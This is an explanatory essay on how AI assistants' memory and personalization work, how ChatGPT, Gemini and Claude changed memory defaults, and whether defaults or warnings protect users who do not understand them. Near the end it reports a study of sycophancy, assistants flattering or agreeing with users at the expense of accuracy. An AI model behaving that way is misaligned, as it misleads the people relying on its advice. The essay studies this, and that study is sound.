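# Safe defaults and opt-in personalization for people who do not understand how an AI assistant works

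## What an assistant carries into a conversation, and who decides it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot answer questions, draft texts and carry out tasks through ordinary conversation. Each is built on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. At first these products carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. In April 2024 OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT, which let users ask it to remember a fact for later chats. Assistants from several companies now do the same, and they also collect information that nobody asked them to keep. Some can also draw on a person's email, photos and files.

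Personalization means changing replies according to the information the system holds about the user. It saves people much repetition, but it also means that two people can type the same question and get different advice without either knowing that a stored fact made the difference. Someone has to guard against the cases where this goes wrong. This could be the user, who can change the settings, the provider, which chose the defaults, or lawmakers, who can forbid some designs. Who should be responsible depends partly on how an assistant "remembers" things.

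### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, often at random but favouring the more likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and on the sequence itself. For an assistant, that sequence is the model context. It contains everything the product gives the model to read for this reply, including the conversation so far, the provider's instructions, and any stored or retrieved information about the user.

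*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three things that people call memory: what training left in the weights, what is currently in the context, and what the product stores outside the model and later puts back into the context. Chatting with the model does not change its weights. If two people ask the same model the same question and the replies differ by more than random sampling would explain, the context is the place to look for the cause.

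Even within one conversation, an assistant can follow what came before because everything is sent to it again. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page for software developers from the maker of Claude, explains that the input for each turn consists of all the earlier messages and replies plus the new message, so a third question is sent with the first two and their answers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), an article from the law firm ZwillGen, describes this as "the model being handed its notes again and again". On the larger Claude models, the context holds up to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words.

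Memory across conversations works the same way over a longer gap. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy. Suppose the user mentions it in March and the product stores a short note. In May the user opens a new chat and asks where to have dinner, without mentioning gluten. The software retrieves the note and adds it to the context with the question. The model's weights haven't changed, but because of the note it lists restaurants that suit the allergy instead of producing a general list. The user's screen shows the question and the reply, but often not the note.

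### The stores behind the context

The current chat is the most obvious source, since the user can scroll up and read it. Custom instructions are text that the user writes once, in the settings, and the product adds to every chat. Only the user writes them, though they may later forget having done so. In ChatGPT, custom instructions can be up to 1,500 characters long on the free plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, and they take effect immediately, even in conversations already under way.

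Saved memories are notes about the user that ChatGPT writes during a conversation, using a tool that stores them outside the chat. Some follow a request ("remember that I'm moving to Lyon"), and the system writes others on its own. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, who had requested their data under EU data protection law and donated it. Of the 2,050 saved memories in these histories, only 84, about 4 percent, followed a message in which the user asked for one. The researchers identified requests by trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that were worded differently, but they would have to have missed more than 900 for requested memories to be the majority.

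Chat-history memory, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025, draws on past conversations without saving a separate note for each item. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photo of a dog and asking it to add a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives, which the request had not mentioned. At the time, ChatGPT kept a running summary of earlier conversations and added it to the context of each new one. Willison had ChatGPT print the summary, which included the home town, a fondness for pelicans, and the average length of Willison's messages. The newer system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* works in the background across many conversations and updates its notes over time, so a trip to Singapore planned for July is recorded in August as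 one the user has taken.

Connected apps are other services that the assistant may read, such as Gmail or Google Photos. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists emails, files, events, photos and videos among the content that can pass from these apps to Gemini. This includes material the user never typed. For example, an assistant with access to the user's inbox can bring a sister's email about her divorce into the context.

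Because the stores are separate, emptying one does not empty the others. Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not delete the memories saved from it, and if a user deletes a saved memory but keeps the old chat, the system may draw the same fact from it again. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that to remove a fact completely, the user has to go through the saved memories, the memory summary, regular and archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

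### Memory and training

Providers may also use chats to train later models, which people easily confuse with memory. Training changes the weights of a future model for everyone who uses it, while memory changes the context for one user, starting with the next conversation. Most products have separate switches for the two. In ChatGPT, the training switch is labeled "Improve the model for everyone" and is on by default for personal accounts; OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes it and the memory controls as "separate settings". Microsoft likewise tells users of Copilot, its assistant, that they can opt out of training and still have personalization on. Turning off training therefore does not stop the assistant from keeping notes, even if the user believes it will.

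Google's "Keep activity" setting controls whether Gemini saves chats, whether Google may train on them, and whether certain connected apps are available. Memory has a separate switch, but it draws on saved chats, so turning off Keep activity should also leave it with no new ones to use. Turning off memory does not necessarily stop every use of stored information. OpenAI still allows limited use of context for safety when ChatGPT's memory is off, in what it calls rare, high-risk situations.

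### Defaults, warnings and limits

One example of the protections a provider can offer is a setting that controls whether Claude may save notes on sensitive topics such as health, race, religion, politics and gender identity.

A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. In Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, notes on sensitive topics are opt-in, meaning they are off until the user turns them on. Anthropic makes ordinary memory on personal plans opt-out, meaning it is on until the user turns it off. A product can also have no default and require the user to choose "save" or "don't save" before continuing, a design known as active choice. Anthropic comes close to this by showing a one-time notice that offers the switch when Claude first declines to save a note because of its topic. But the setting stays off if the user ignores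 the notice, so there is still a default.

Memory has consequences whether it is switched on or off. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of something a user might want in memory, for recipes. An allergy is a health matter, and Claude will not carry it from one chat to the next until the user finds the switch and turns memory on.

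A warning is any notice, label or reminder that informs the user without changing the system's behaviour. For example, once a user has turned sensitive topics on, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something on one of them. The notice does not prevent the save, but Anthropic has attached a control to it, which many warnings lack. If the user declines the notice, Claude also removes the sensitive items it has already saved.

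An architectural limit is a restriction built into the product that users cannot remove by changing a setting. For example, Claude does not save government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if a user has turned sensitive topics on and asks it to.

### The naive user

A naive user is someone who cannot predict what information the system holds or how that information affects its replies. The term describes what a person knows about the system, not their intelligence or education. Lin makes a similar point about folk theories, the informal pictures people use to make sense of a technology, which researchers and policymakers hold as well as lay people, sometimes alongside a correct technical account. Lin finds folk theories in the AI policies of scholarly publishers. For example, the American Psychological Association warns that the organization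 running a generative AI will likely have access to whatever people enter. This warning treats products with quite different rules for storage and reuse as a single risk.

Lin also cites a 2024 randomized trial on diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored only 2 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, a gap that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The trial did not concern memory, and a later one got better results by changing how clinicians and the model worked together. Still, the 2024 trial suggests that being an expert physician does not make someone an expert in the tool.

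Willison is a harder case, being a self-described power user who had written about language models for years. Willison was testing how well one of them could guess the location of a photograph. The photograph showed Willison's own neighbourhood, and ChatGPT could find the town in earlier chats, so Willison had to restart the experiment. A year before, *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) had explained that a model starts each new chat with no memory of earlier ones. That was broadly right at the time, apart from the short notes that ChatGPT had just begun to keep, but a later product update made it wrong for many users. Even an expert can be naive about a particular assistant or a recent change to it.

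### One question in two contexts

Dash and colleagues discuss one saved memory recording that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The researchers used an OpenAI model to classify the saved memories, and it labeled 52 percent of them as containing psychological information about the user.

Suppose a user with this note has a job offer from a two-year-old company at 20 percent more pay. Their current job is secure, but they have stopped learning in it, and they ask the assistant whether to accept the offer. Both replies below are invented.

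With an empty context, the assistant might reply, "From what you describe, I lean towards taking it, provided the company has at least eighteen months of funding and you have six months of savings. I would ask about their funding before signing. If you have already stopped learning in your current job, another year there is unlikely to help."

With the note in its context, the model might write: "A secure job is worth a lot, and a young company brings pressure that not everyone enjoys. There is no harm in waiting for an offer that feels right. You could start by asking your manager for a new project."

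The second reply is courteous and sensible, and it never mentions fear. But the note was part of the input from which the model computed each token, and it made talk of pressure and waiting more likely. The user sees only this reply and may well take it for a judgement on the offer. The note could also have helped the user. The best reply might be one that said openly, "you have told me that fear of failure weighs on you in decisions like this; is it weighing on you now?" The note may also be wrong or out of date. Loomba and Leong imagine an assistant that is told about a friend's love of sponge cake and infers that the user no longer has a gluten allergy. An assistant could similarly record one anxious evening before an interview as a fear of failure.

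OpenAI gives the example of someone asking what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a long checklist of parts that must match. With memory, it names the person's camera, housing and two flash units, and recommends a particular trigger. If ChatGPT has stored the wrong camera, the owner will notice at the first line, whereas nothing in the invented career advice would prompt the user to check.

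A user who grew suspicious could look for the note. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, but OpenAI cautions that they may not show every factor, and the memory summary also leaves out details. Asking again in a temporary chat would not be enough by itself, because temporary chats write no new memories but can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the conversation begins.

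Where memory is on until users turn it off, they have to know about that note to be safe, and they have to suspect its influence before they have any reason to look for it. A warning can make them suspicious, but they still have to work out how the note could affect advice about a job. Keeping personalization off until users ask for it protects people who have never thought about notes at all, but they don't get the answer about the flash trigger. With a limit on what the assistant can use, the provider or the lawmaker who imposes it has to know about the risk instead, and has to decide in advance, for millions of strangers, which facts about a person should not affect an answer.

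## The case for memory that is on until the user turns it off

On most new personal accounts, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude carry information between conversations by default. The companies' announcements justify memory by saying that people tire of repeating themselves and that replies improve when the assistant knows who is asking. Having memory on by default also makes it available to the users who know least, who would never find the setting if it started off.

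### What memory by default offers

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives small, everyday examples. A kindergarten teacher has 25 pupils and prefers 50-minute lessons with a follow-up activity. Once ChatGPT has stored these details, it bases every lesson plan on them. A parent who once mentioned that their toddler loves jellyfish asks for a birthday card and gets a jellyfish in a party hat. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) compares chatbots without memory to brilliant interns whose minds go blank after every meeting.

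To show how memory changes replies, OpenAI compares two plans for a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the waterfront, Chinatown and the food halls. With memory, it has notes that the traveller likes photographing wildlife, wants strong air conditioning and dislikes cramped seating, so it suggests a bird park, a night safari and restaurants that take reservations. The first plan is decent, but the traveller would need several more messages to turn it into the second.

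No company states the third reason exactly as above, but OpenAI comes close when it explains why saved memories were not enough. They depended on strong cues, such as an explicit "remember", and the company compares using them to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* also quotes the company's complaint that the old system "relied on users to manually manage updates". If ChatGPT had waited for a request each time, nearly all the saved memories that Dash and colleagues examined would not exist.

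This argument is partly about fairness. A feature that works only for people who know about it mostly serves people who already understand the product. If memory is off by default, the enthusiast who reads release notes turns it on in the first week, while the teacher keeps typing "25 pupils, 50 minutes" every Sunday evening. A default that helps teachers without their having to study the product is attractive, provided that they would want it, it works, and they can turn it off when it doesn't.

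### What the companies switched on, and when

In February 2024, OpenAI began a trial of saved memories with a small portion of users on the free plan and on Plus, a paid plan, to learn how useful the feature was. By September 2024, it had reached free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts. After feedback from the trial, OpenAI had added a message that appears when ChatGPT saves something.

OpenAI added chat-history memory for Plus and Pro subscribers on 10 April 2025. It left the feature off for those who had already turned memory off but turned it on for the rest, so a user who had never objected to a short list of notes now had an assistant that drew on all their past conversations. OpenAI did not at first offer the feature in the European Economic Area (the EU with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), the UK or Switzerland, citing a need for further regulatory reviews, according to *OpenAI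 Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations*.

Free users got a lighter version on 3 June 2025. In those same European countries, a prompt invited them to turn it on. Elsewhere, every free user who had memory on got it automatically, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

The self-updating system followed on 4 June 2026, replacing the list of separate notes with a summary that users could review. Plus and Pro subscribers in the US got it first and could switch back to the old list in the settings. Free users had to wait for reasons of quality and cost. OpenAI first had to reduce the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

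Until summer 2026, OpenAI's temporary chats neither used memories nor created any. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI began letting users start a temporary chat with access to their memories, custom instructions and connected apps. OpenAI describes the unpersonalized version as the default in its release notes, but in its help article it tells users to select that version themselves. Two days after the change, Notebookcheck found the new menu on a free account in Germany, though OpenAI had listed only the Plus, Pro and Business plans.

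Google turned on memory of past chats in Gemini from 13 August 2025, at first in some countries and with a single model. PPC Land's *Google Gemini now learns from your chats unless you turn it off* noted that it did so "without requiring explicit consent". By contrast, when Google let Gemini combine information from Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search for paying subscribers in the US, it left every connection off until the user chose it (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*).

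Anthropic started more cautiously. Claude at first looked through earlier chats only when the user asked, a restriction the company said was for privacy, according to TechRadar's *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*. Automatic memory reached Team and Enterprise customers in September 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* called it "fully optional" and told users to enable it in the settings. Max subscribers got it on 23 October 2025 and Pro subscribers over the following two weeks, and they still had to turn it on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces memory feature for Claude Pro and Max*. Free users followed on 2 March 2026.

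By 25 August 2026 Anthropic was describing memory as on by default for Free, Pro and Max. The default for subscribers had changed from off to on at some point in those ten months. Anthropic's *Release notes* show when memory reached each personal plan but do not mention the change of default. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*, a guide written after the March rollout, already describes the settings as on.

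Workplace accounts are also moving toward memory that is on by default. In August 2026, Anthropic said that memory was off on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turned it on. In most organizations created on or after 31 October 2026, memory is on from the start for each member, but members of older organizations still have to turn it on themselves.

| Product | Feature | Default | Plan | Region | Date |
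|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories | On, with an off switch | Free, Plus, Team, Enterprise | No limit stated | Sept 2024 |
| ChatGPT | Chat-history memory | On if memory was on | Plus, Pro | Outside the EEA, UK and Switzerland | Apr 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Chat-history memory, lighter version | On if memory was on | Free | Outside the EEA, UK and Switzerland | June 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Chat-history memory, lighter version | Off, with a prompt | Free | EEA, UK, Switzerland | June 2025 |
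| ChatGPT | Self-updating memory with a summary | Replaces saved memories; users can switch back | Plus, Pro, then Free and Go | US first | June 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Personalized temporary chats | Off, chosen chat by chat | Plus, Pro, Business | No limit stated | Aug 2026 |
| Gemini | Past chats | On | Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro first | Selected countries | Aug 2025 |
| Gemini | Connected apps (Personal Intelligence) | Off, with an invitation | AI Pro, AI Ultra | US | Jan 2026 |
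| Claude | Memory | Off | Team, Enterprise | No limit stated | Sept 2025 |
| Claude | Memory | Off | Max, then Pro | No limit stated | Oct 2025 |
| Claude | Memory | On | Free, Pro, Max | No limit stated | By Aug 2026 |
| Claude | Sensitive topics | Off | All plans with memory | No limit stated | Aug 2026 |
| Claude | Memory | On in most new organizations | Team, Enterprise | No limit stated | Oct 2026 |

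For ordinary conversation, companies have changed the default from memory off to memory on, or from a narrow memory to a broad one. This is good evidence of what the companies prefer but weaker evidence of what users want, because memory also helps companies keep their users. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT becomes more useful the more they use it, and a user with two years of stored context would have to start again with a rival. Anthropic makes switching easier with an experimental feature that lets users import memories from other assistants and export them from Claude.

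### Repetition and better replies

People may not need automatic memory to avoid explaining the same thing twice. The teacher could write the class size and lesson length into custom instructions once, or ask ChatGPT to remember these details. Since July 2026, most paying ChatGPT users have had 5,000 characters for custom instructions.

OpenAI answers that such notes go out of date and nobody updates them. It gives the example of a user who told ChatGPT they were in Singapore and who, back home in California, asks for takeaway that is open tonight. With the old note in its context, ChatGPT recommends places that are open in Singapore at five in the morning. Automatic revision helps here, because people's locations, deadlines and plans change faster than anyone edits a settings page. The advantage is slight for the teacher's 25 pupils. The example also supports automatic updating rather than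 memory that is on by default, since a system can revise its own notes and still stay off until the user turns it on.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's scores in support of the claim that replies improve. Between the 2025 and 2026 systems, recall of facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, adherence to preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent, and the score on prompts where the passage of time changes the right answer rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent. OpenAI tests recall by asking questions that call for a fact about the user and giving credit when the reply uses that fact correctly.

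All of these figures compare one memory system with another, so they don't show how either compares with no memory at all. They also would not capture the problem in the invented job-offer example, where the model uses a true note about fear of failure and may give worse advice because of it. The last pair of scores also shows that the system paying users had in 2025, which was on by default in most countries, failed nearly half of the time-sensitive prompts. OpenAI chose those prompts because time mattered in them, so probably a far smaller share of everyday replies went wrong in this way.

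Since April 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT has given "Fast answers" to some common requests, such as naming the Seven Wonders of the World, without drawing on memory or past chats.

The best evidence a company has offered for a permissive default concerns health data. ChatGPT's Health feature lets adults in the US connect medical records and data from Apple's health app. From 14 September 2026, new connections follow the user's general permission setting for connected apps. Unless the user has changed it, that setting allows ChatGPT to use the data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI said it made this change because more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to allow such use.

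This is the right kind of reason for changing a default, because people had an alternative, most of them chose the same way, and the new default saves the next user a step. Someone who had set all connected apps to ask first also keeps that protection. But these people had already decided to connect their medical records, so their choices are a poor guide to what someone who has never heard of memory would want. Even among people just like them, up to 300 in every thousand would now get a permission they would not have given. The companies offered no comparable figure when they announced memory itself.

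### Why chats are on and email is off

According to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, past chats are on in Gemini "to help Gemini give you more relevant responses". On relevance alone, the case for turning on connected apps such as email and photos by default is at least as strong. Woodward, a Google vice president, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size of the family minivan. Gemini found the size, suggested all-weather tyres after finding family road trips in Google Photos, and read the licence plate from a picture.

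Google says it leaves the app connections off for privacy, so that users can choose which apps to connect. Woodward does not explain why privacy requires a choice about the inbox but not about months of conversations with Gemini. Concerns about accuracy may also have played a part. Woodward warns that Gemini can connect unrelated topics, struggle with changes such as a divorce, and wrongly infer from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a user loves golf, when the user only went there for their son. Google also said it was starting with a small group to learn.

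OpenAI makes a similar distinction. ChatGPT's access to a device's location, added in March 2026, is off until the user enables it. Computer History, which has let ChatGPT refer to what a person did in other apps and websites on a Mac since August 2026, is also off until enabled. OpenAI describes both as optional and gives no further reason for leaving them off.

These products treat anything a person types to the assistant as offered for its use, but require separate permission for emails, photos or location history. No company states this as a rule, but it fits a common expectation, because users choose to chat with the assistant, while their inboxes are full of things other people wrote for other purposes. But people also have particular purposes when they chat. Someone who asks about a rash on Monday wants help with the rash, and has not offered it as background for Friday's questions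 about a beach holiday.

Anthropic divides conversations by topic, so Claude does not remember a rash the user mentions unless the user has opted in. Anthropic says it offers this setting because some people find it useful for Claude to remember things that others consider sensitive. Claude never stores certain items, such as immigration status, and the company cites the user's safety and privacy as the reason. Since November 2026, some subscribers in the US have been able to link financial accounts, and Anthropic designed Claude not to save anything to memory from a chat in which it has used those accounts.

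OpenAI took a similar position in 2024, when it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health unless the user explicitly asked. In its current help article, OpenAI warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and advises people to review their settings or use an unpersonalized temporary chat. OpenAI may well still be steering ChatGPT this way, but its advice is only useful to people who know that memory can contain sensitive information.

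An opt-in feature also tends to stay on once a user agrees to it, so from then on it works like an opt-out one. According to Google's help pages, once a user has turned on Personal Intelligence, it is on by default in each new chat. A person who connects Gmail to ChatGPT to find one invoice may later get recommendations based on other emails.

### Memory in regulated workplaces

The newer self-updating memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated industries, because OpenAI's business associate agreement does not cover it. Under US health privacy law, a hospital that lets an outside company handle patient records needs this kind of agreement, which binds the company to protect them. Staff who use the memory therefore must not enter patients' health information. An administrator may still allow it for certain roles, but OpenAI advises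 administrators to review who will get access and to tell those people about the restriction.

Anthropic likewise leaves memory off by default for organizations covered by the same health privacy law, those on its government platforms, and those using Claude for Teachers. It gives no reason in its help article. A year earlier, it had regarded work as the safer place to introduce memory. It said that memory raised new safety considerations and that it had designed the feature to be useful at work while avoiding sensitive conversations. It promised more testing before expanding availability.

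OpenAI's restriction concerns legal responsibility for records, so none of this shows that memory makes answers worse for a nurse than for anyone else. The restriction does show another way to deal with people who overlook settings. A nurse is as likely as the teacher to miss a switch, but OpenAI does not treat that as a reason to have memory on by default. An administrator reads the terms, makes a decision and informs the staff, while a patient who describes the same illness to ChatGPT at home has no administrator to do this.

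### Controls for people who do not know they need them

Finally, the companies assure users that they stay in control, and the controls are extensive. A Claude user can read, edit or delete each topic in memory, pause memory, erase it, or turn it off for a single chat. ChatGPT users can type corrections into the memory summary or open the sources listed under a reply. Gemini has a "Try without personalization" button, which regenerates the reply without the stored information. A button like that would let the person with the job offer compare the two pieces of advice, but they may have no reason to press it.

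ChatGPT displays a message when it saves a memory, but the memory may not affect an answer until months later. Syracuse University opens its guide with "If Claude has started feeling more familiar lately, there's a reason", then explains that Claude has been building a picture of the user "quietly, in the background". The writer evidently expected readers to have noticed a change without knowing its cause.

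Even people who have learned the controls can miss later changes to them. Deleting a conversation used to remove it from Claude's memory summary, but notes made from a deleted conversation now remain until the user deletes them separately. In August 2026, owners who turned memory off for their organization permanently erased everyone's notes. By November, doing so only stopped Claude from using the notes, which could return if an owner turned memory back on.

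Turning off memory or chat saving can also disable other features. Claude's monthly recap of a person's activity requires memory, and so does ChatGPT's Computer History. Gemini's Personal Intelligence is unavailable to anyone who has turned off Keep activity, the setting that saves their chats. Some people who leave a setting on may only want the feature that depends on it.

The most doubtful part of the case is the claim that naive users would never find a setting that is off by default, because the companies are good at drawing attention to their settings. Google shows eligible users a card on Gemini's home screen inviting them to try Personal Intelligence. The card has a "Get started" button, followed by the choices "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". OpenAI turned on chat-history memory by default for free users outside Europe but prompted those in Europe, so even Europeans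 who knew nothing about settings had a chance to accept it.

A provider could reply that people dismiss such prompts by pressing the nearest button, so their yes is no better informed than their silence would have been. This objection is fair and applies to any design that relies on asking, because a prompt helps people find the setting but doesn't ensure that they understand it.

How often a company repeats the question also matters. Anthropic shows its notice about sensitive topics once. Google does not say in its setup instructions whether the card comes back after someone taps "Don't connect". If an invitation keeps returning, users must decline it each time to keep memory off, but accepting once keeps memory on until they find the setting and change it. The companies do not describe a card that asks people with memory on whether they want to turn it off.

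In Claude on the web, a chat that the user started with memory off has a crossed-out icon next to its title. A chat with memory on has no icon, so only people who already knew enough to turn memory off see the icon.

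## The case for telling users and leaving the choice to them

Anthropic could instead mark the chats where memory is on with an icon, and let people tap it to see what Claude has stored about them. Everyone would keep the feature, and anyone who disliked what they found could turn it off. Warnings in general are attractive because they leave the assistant as it is and give users the information to decide for themselves.

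### What users know and providers don't

Suppose two people have the same saved note about a fear of failure. One has turned down two good jobs out of nerves and wants the assistant to mention the fear whenever a big decision comes up. The other was describing one bad week and would be embarrassed to learn the note exists. The provider cannot tell them apart from the note alone, so any default will be wrong for one of them. If it tells them about the note, each will know whether to keep it. Users are also the best judges of whether a note is true, since nobody else can say for certain whether, for example, they still avoid gluten.

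Leaving the choice to users also respects their judgment. A provider that keeps memory off, or rules out some uses of it, is deciding for adults who may have good reasons to want the opposite. Someone with a chronic illness may want every recipe, holiday plan and exercise routine to take it into account, and a notice doesn't prevent that. Notices may even help people who never read them, because journalists and consumer groups read them, and a company that has to describe its product in public has some reason to avoid designs it would be ashamed to describe.

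Providers can inform people at several moments. They can show a notice when someone first opens the product or a new feature, and a message such as "Memory updated" when the system saves something. They can also list stored items that contributed to a reply, and remind users during a long conversation that they are talking to a machine. Schools and companies can teach people how assistants work before they see any of these notices.

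### From notice to action

A notice can change what happens only if the user sees it, reads it, understands it and acts on it. Researchers who study warnings use models that list steps like these to find out where a warning fails. *You've Been Warned* applied one of them, the Communication-Human Information Processing model, to browser warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

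Suppose an assistant shows a notice whenever memory has affected a reply. Say that 60 percent of users see it, 40 percent of those who see it read it, half of those who read it understand it, and 30 percent of those who understand it do something about it. These numbers are invented. Each one applies only to the people who got through the step before, so the chance that a user gets through all four is their product:

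0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.036

Of 1,000 users, 600 see the notice, 240 read it, 120 understand it and 36 act. If the provider makes the notice impossible to miss, 60 act. If it instead makes the text clear enough for every reader to understand, 72 act. If it does both, 120 act, which is still only about one user in eight.

Of the other 964 people in the original example, 84 understood the notice and did nothing, perhaps because they were happy with memory as it was. They made an informed choice, which is the purpose of a notice, so a defender of warnings can add them to the first 36 and claim 120 successes. The difficulty is that memory also stays on for the remaining 880, and the provider cannot distinguish their silence from consent.

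### The record of mandated disclosure

Lawmakers have relied on this chain for decades. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed laws that require one party to give another information, in areas including consumer credit, medical consent, contracts and constitutional rights. They concluded from the empirical literature that such laws fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm the people they are meant to help. They blame the politics of passing these laws, the incentives of those who must write the disclosures and, most of all, people's limited ability to use them. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book that followed, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

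Other scholars, writing in The Regulatory Review, thought this went too far. One objected that the book ignores many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Another valued its catalogue of disclosure's failures but doubted that they justified giving up on disclosure altogether. A third agreed that disclosure fails but called it a "fig leaf" for missing regulation, which lets firms take advantage of consumers they have duly informed.

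The third reply is the most relevant to AI memory. A company that has shown a notice can say that the user knew, even if the user didn't read it. Product-safety engineers rank warnings last for a related reason, and prefer to remove a hazard or put a guard on it where they can. But "cannot be fixed" is a strong claim, and browser makers have fixed at least one warning.

### What browser warnings achieved

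Browsers can record how people respond to warnings, so researchers do not have to rely on what people say they would do. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used such records to study more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013. Earlier laboratory studies had been discouraging. In one, 15 of 22 participants quickly clicked through a warning without reading it, and only one could later tell the researchers what it had said.

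In ordinary use, people behaved much more carefully. They clicked through only 9 to 23 percent of warnings about phishing and malicious software. SSL warnings appear when someone may be able to intercept the connection to a website, and people clicked through 33 percent of these in Firefox but 70.2 percent in Chrome.

The two browsers were warning about the same danger, so the design probably accounted for part of the difference. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past the warning, and by default Firefox then remembered the exception. Chrome users needed one click, but they saw the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings when they saw them more often. This fits habituation, in which repeated exposure weakens a response, but the study was observational, so people who saw many warnings may also have differed in other ways. Technically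 skilled users also appeared to ignore warnings more often than others, though some may have judged correctly that they were safe.

Warnings also work better when they interrupt people. A passive warning appears beside whatever the user is doing, while an active one stops them and requires a decision. *You've Been Warned* compared the two with simulated phishing attacks on 60 people. Akhawe and Felt report that the attacks fooled 90 percent of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45 percent of those who saw its active one, and nobody who saw Firefox's active warning.

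Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues hoped that users would understand the danger, or at least stay safe if they didn't. They replaced a paragraph about certificates and operating systems with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. This lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

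The new text barely improved understanding. In one of several short surveys, which drew 7,537 responses in all, people chose between two answers about what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email. With the old text, 37.7 percent chose correctly. With the new text, 49.2 percent did, which is about the rate expected from guessing. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18 percent picked bank statements as the information at risk, whichever of Chrome's two texts they saw. Most thought everything on the list was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

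People heeded Google's redesigned SSL warning much more often than the old one. In a month-long experiment in 2014, they heeded 30.9 percent of the old warnings. The new text in the old layout raised this to only 32.1 percent, but the new text in a new layout raised it to 58.3 percent. The new layout had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". After Google released this version to everyone, the share rose from 37 to 62 percent, and it was still 61 percent several months later. Most users saw an SSL warning once a month or less, which may be why they did not get used to the new one.

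These results are a problem for the four-step chain, because people can act on a warning they have not understood if the designer makes one action easy. They are also a problem for the argument from respect. Google could push everyone towards leaving the site because that was nearly always the safer choice. No such choice exists for memory, since some people are better off with it on. If OpenAI showed a bright button to turn memory off and hid the link to keep it, many users might press the button without knowing what it did. The notice would then work much like a default, and users would have made no more of a choice than before. Warnings that leave the decision to users rely on understanding, which Google did not manage to improve much.

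### Labels on chatbots

Recent experiments have tested labels on AI systems directly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Among its 2,610 participants, a control group saw no label, and each of the other groups saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout: a basic disclosure that the system was AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or the same warning with an explanation of the possible impact.

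The basic disclosure made no detectable difference. The two sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the system, their belief in its objectivity and their intention to use it again, but had only a limited effect on how far they followed its advice. The effects on perception were also small, and the largest, on moral trust, was 0.18 standard deviations. If trust is roughly normally distributed, a random person who saw the warning would trust the system less than a random person who didn't about 55 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The warnings did not make people feel less understood or cared for by the assistant.

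The banner was always on the screen, and enough people took it in that opinions of the assistant fell. But they seem not to have corrected for the flattery. Someone who knows that an assistant flatters people still doesn't know which of its sentences to discount. A person asking about a job offer would be in the same position if a banner said only that memory was on. Such a label could even do harm if people believed they had allowed for the influence when they had not. Labels like these may also reduce visits, which gives a company little reason to add them voluntarily.

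In a more encouraging experiment, described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Before the chat, one group saw a label identifying it as AI, another saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them, and a control group saw neither. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

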